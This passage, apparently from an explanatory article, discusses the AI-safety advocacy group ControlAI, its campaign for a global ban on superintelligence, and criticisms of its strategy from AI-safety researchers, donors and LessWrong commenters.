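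ControlAI also depends on research done by others. If the experiments it cites in briefings turned out to be flawed, it couldn't run better ones itself, because it has no laboratory. Researchers, on the other hand, may find something alarming but have nobody whose job is to get a law passed in response.

### Criticism from within AI safety

ControlAI is openly hostile to the leading AI companies, including those that talk most about safety. Amadori, who co-wrote the appeal, has criticised the plans of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that a rival country would go to war if it couldn't be sure that nobody was building superintelligence. Even if the plans worked, he thinks they would create a single unrivalled power, and he doesn't trust Amodei or any group of countries to create one. He accepts that a ban wouldn't solve the problem permanently, but thinks it would give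 people decades to work on it.

Some people in AI safety would rather have careful companies build powerful AI than try to stop everyone, and many safety researchers work at those companies. Longterm Wiki describes tension over this between ControlAI and leading figures in effective altruism, and reports that some donors doubt any global ban is feasible.

Miotti and colleagues repeat ControlAI's complaint about experts who fear extinction but don't say so publicly, including many researchers at AI companies, and blame these experts for the lack of progress towards a treaty. They write that politicians find a single signature on a statement weak and "almost fake". Yet ControlAI's own briefings begin with the signatures on the 2023 extinction statement.

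The events of September 2026 partly support them. When Anthropic researchers spoke publicly about extinction, MPs questioned the Prime Minister about it almost immediately. But the researchers' warnings were influential because they came from inside a company that ControlAI tells people not to trust. If everyone who was worried had refused to work there, nobody could have given those warnings from inside it.

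ControlAI also thinks other safety groups rely too much on exceptional people. Its example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Miotti and colleagues call it excellent but point out that nobody can publish a book like that every week, whereas ControlAI can always hire another adviser. It is true that advisers are easier to add, but one book can also improve the arguments that hundreds of advisers use. Miotti and colleagues say that with $500 million a year they would fund groups with other approaches, provided those groups were candid about superintelligence.

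The most serious objection on LessWrong was that warning governments could make things worse. One reader argued that early warnings about AI had led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, because ambitious people heard that AI was dangerous and decided to build it themselves. Politicians might likewise hear that superintelligence is powerful and try to get it first. This worry isn't far-fetched, since President Trump has said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The reader wanted a movement of ordinary voters that was prepared to overrule people in power.

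An author replied that those companies' founders were entrepreneurs and researchers who did what such people normally do, while democratic decisions involve many more people and should favour caution. He also said he was sure everyone would die without a global ban, and knew of no way to get one without making the public and politicians aware of the danger. The risk of starting a race hardly matters to someone that certain. But someone who thinks extinction is unlikely has much more to lose if the warnings backfire, so his reply won't persuade many of the people who raised the objection. Another reader made the better argument that many powerful people already know how valuable AI could be, so further warnings may not add much to the race.

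People also disagreed about whether ControlAI should spend its money in Britain. A reader who admired its British results thought at least 90% of its growth should be in the United States, because American politicians pay little attention to laws made elsewhere and mostly deride the EU's AI Act. ControlAI replied that two or three determined middle-sized countries could start negotiations that the US later took over. It also said that having dozens of British lawmakers on its list had helped persuade politicians in other countries to take the subject seriously. The Canadian campaign is consistent with that claim, but so far there is little sign that British support has had the same effect in Washington.
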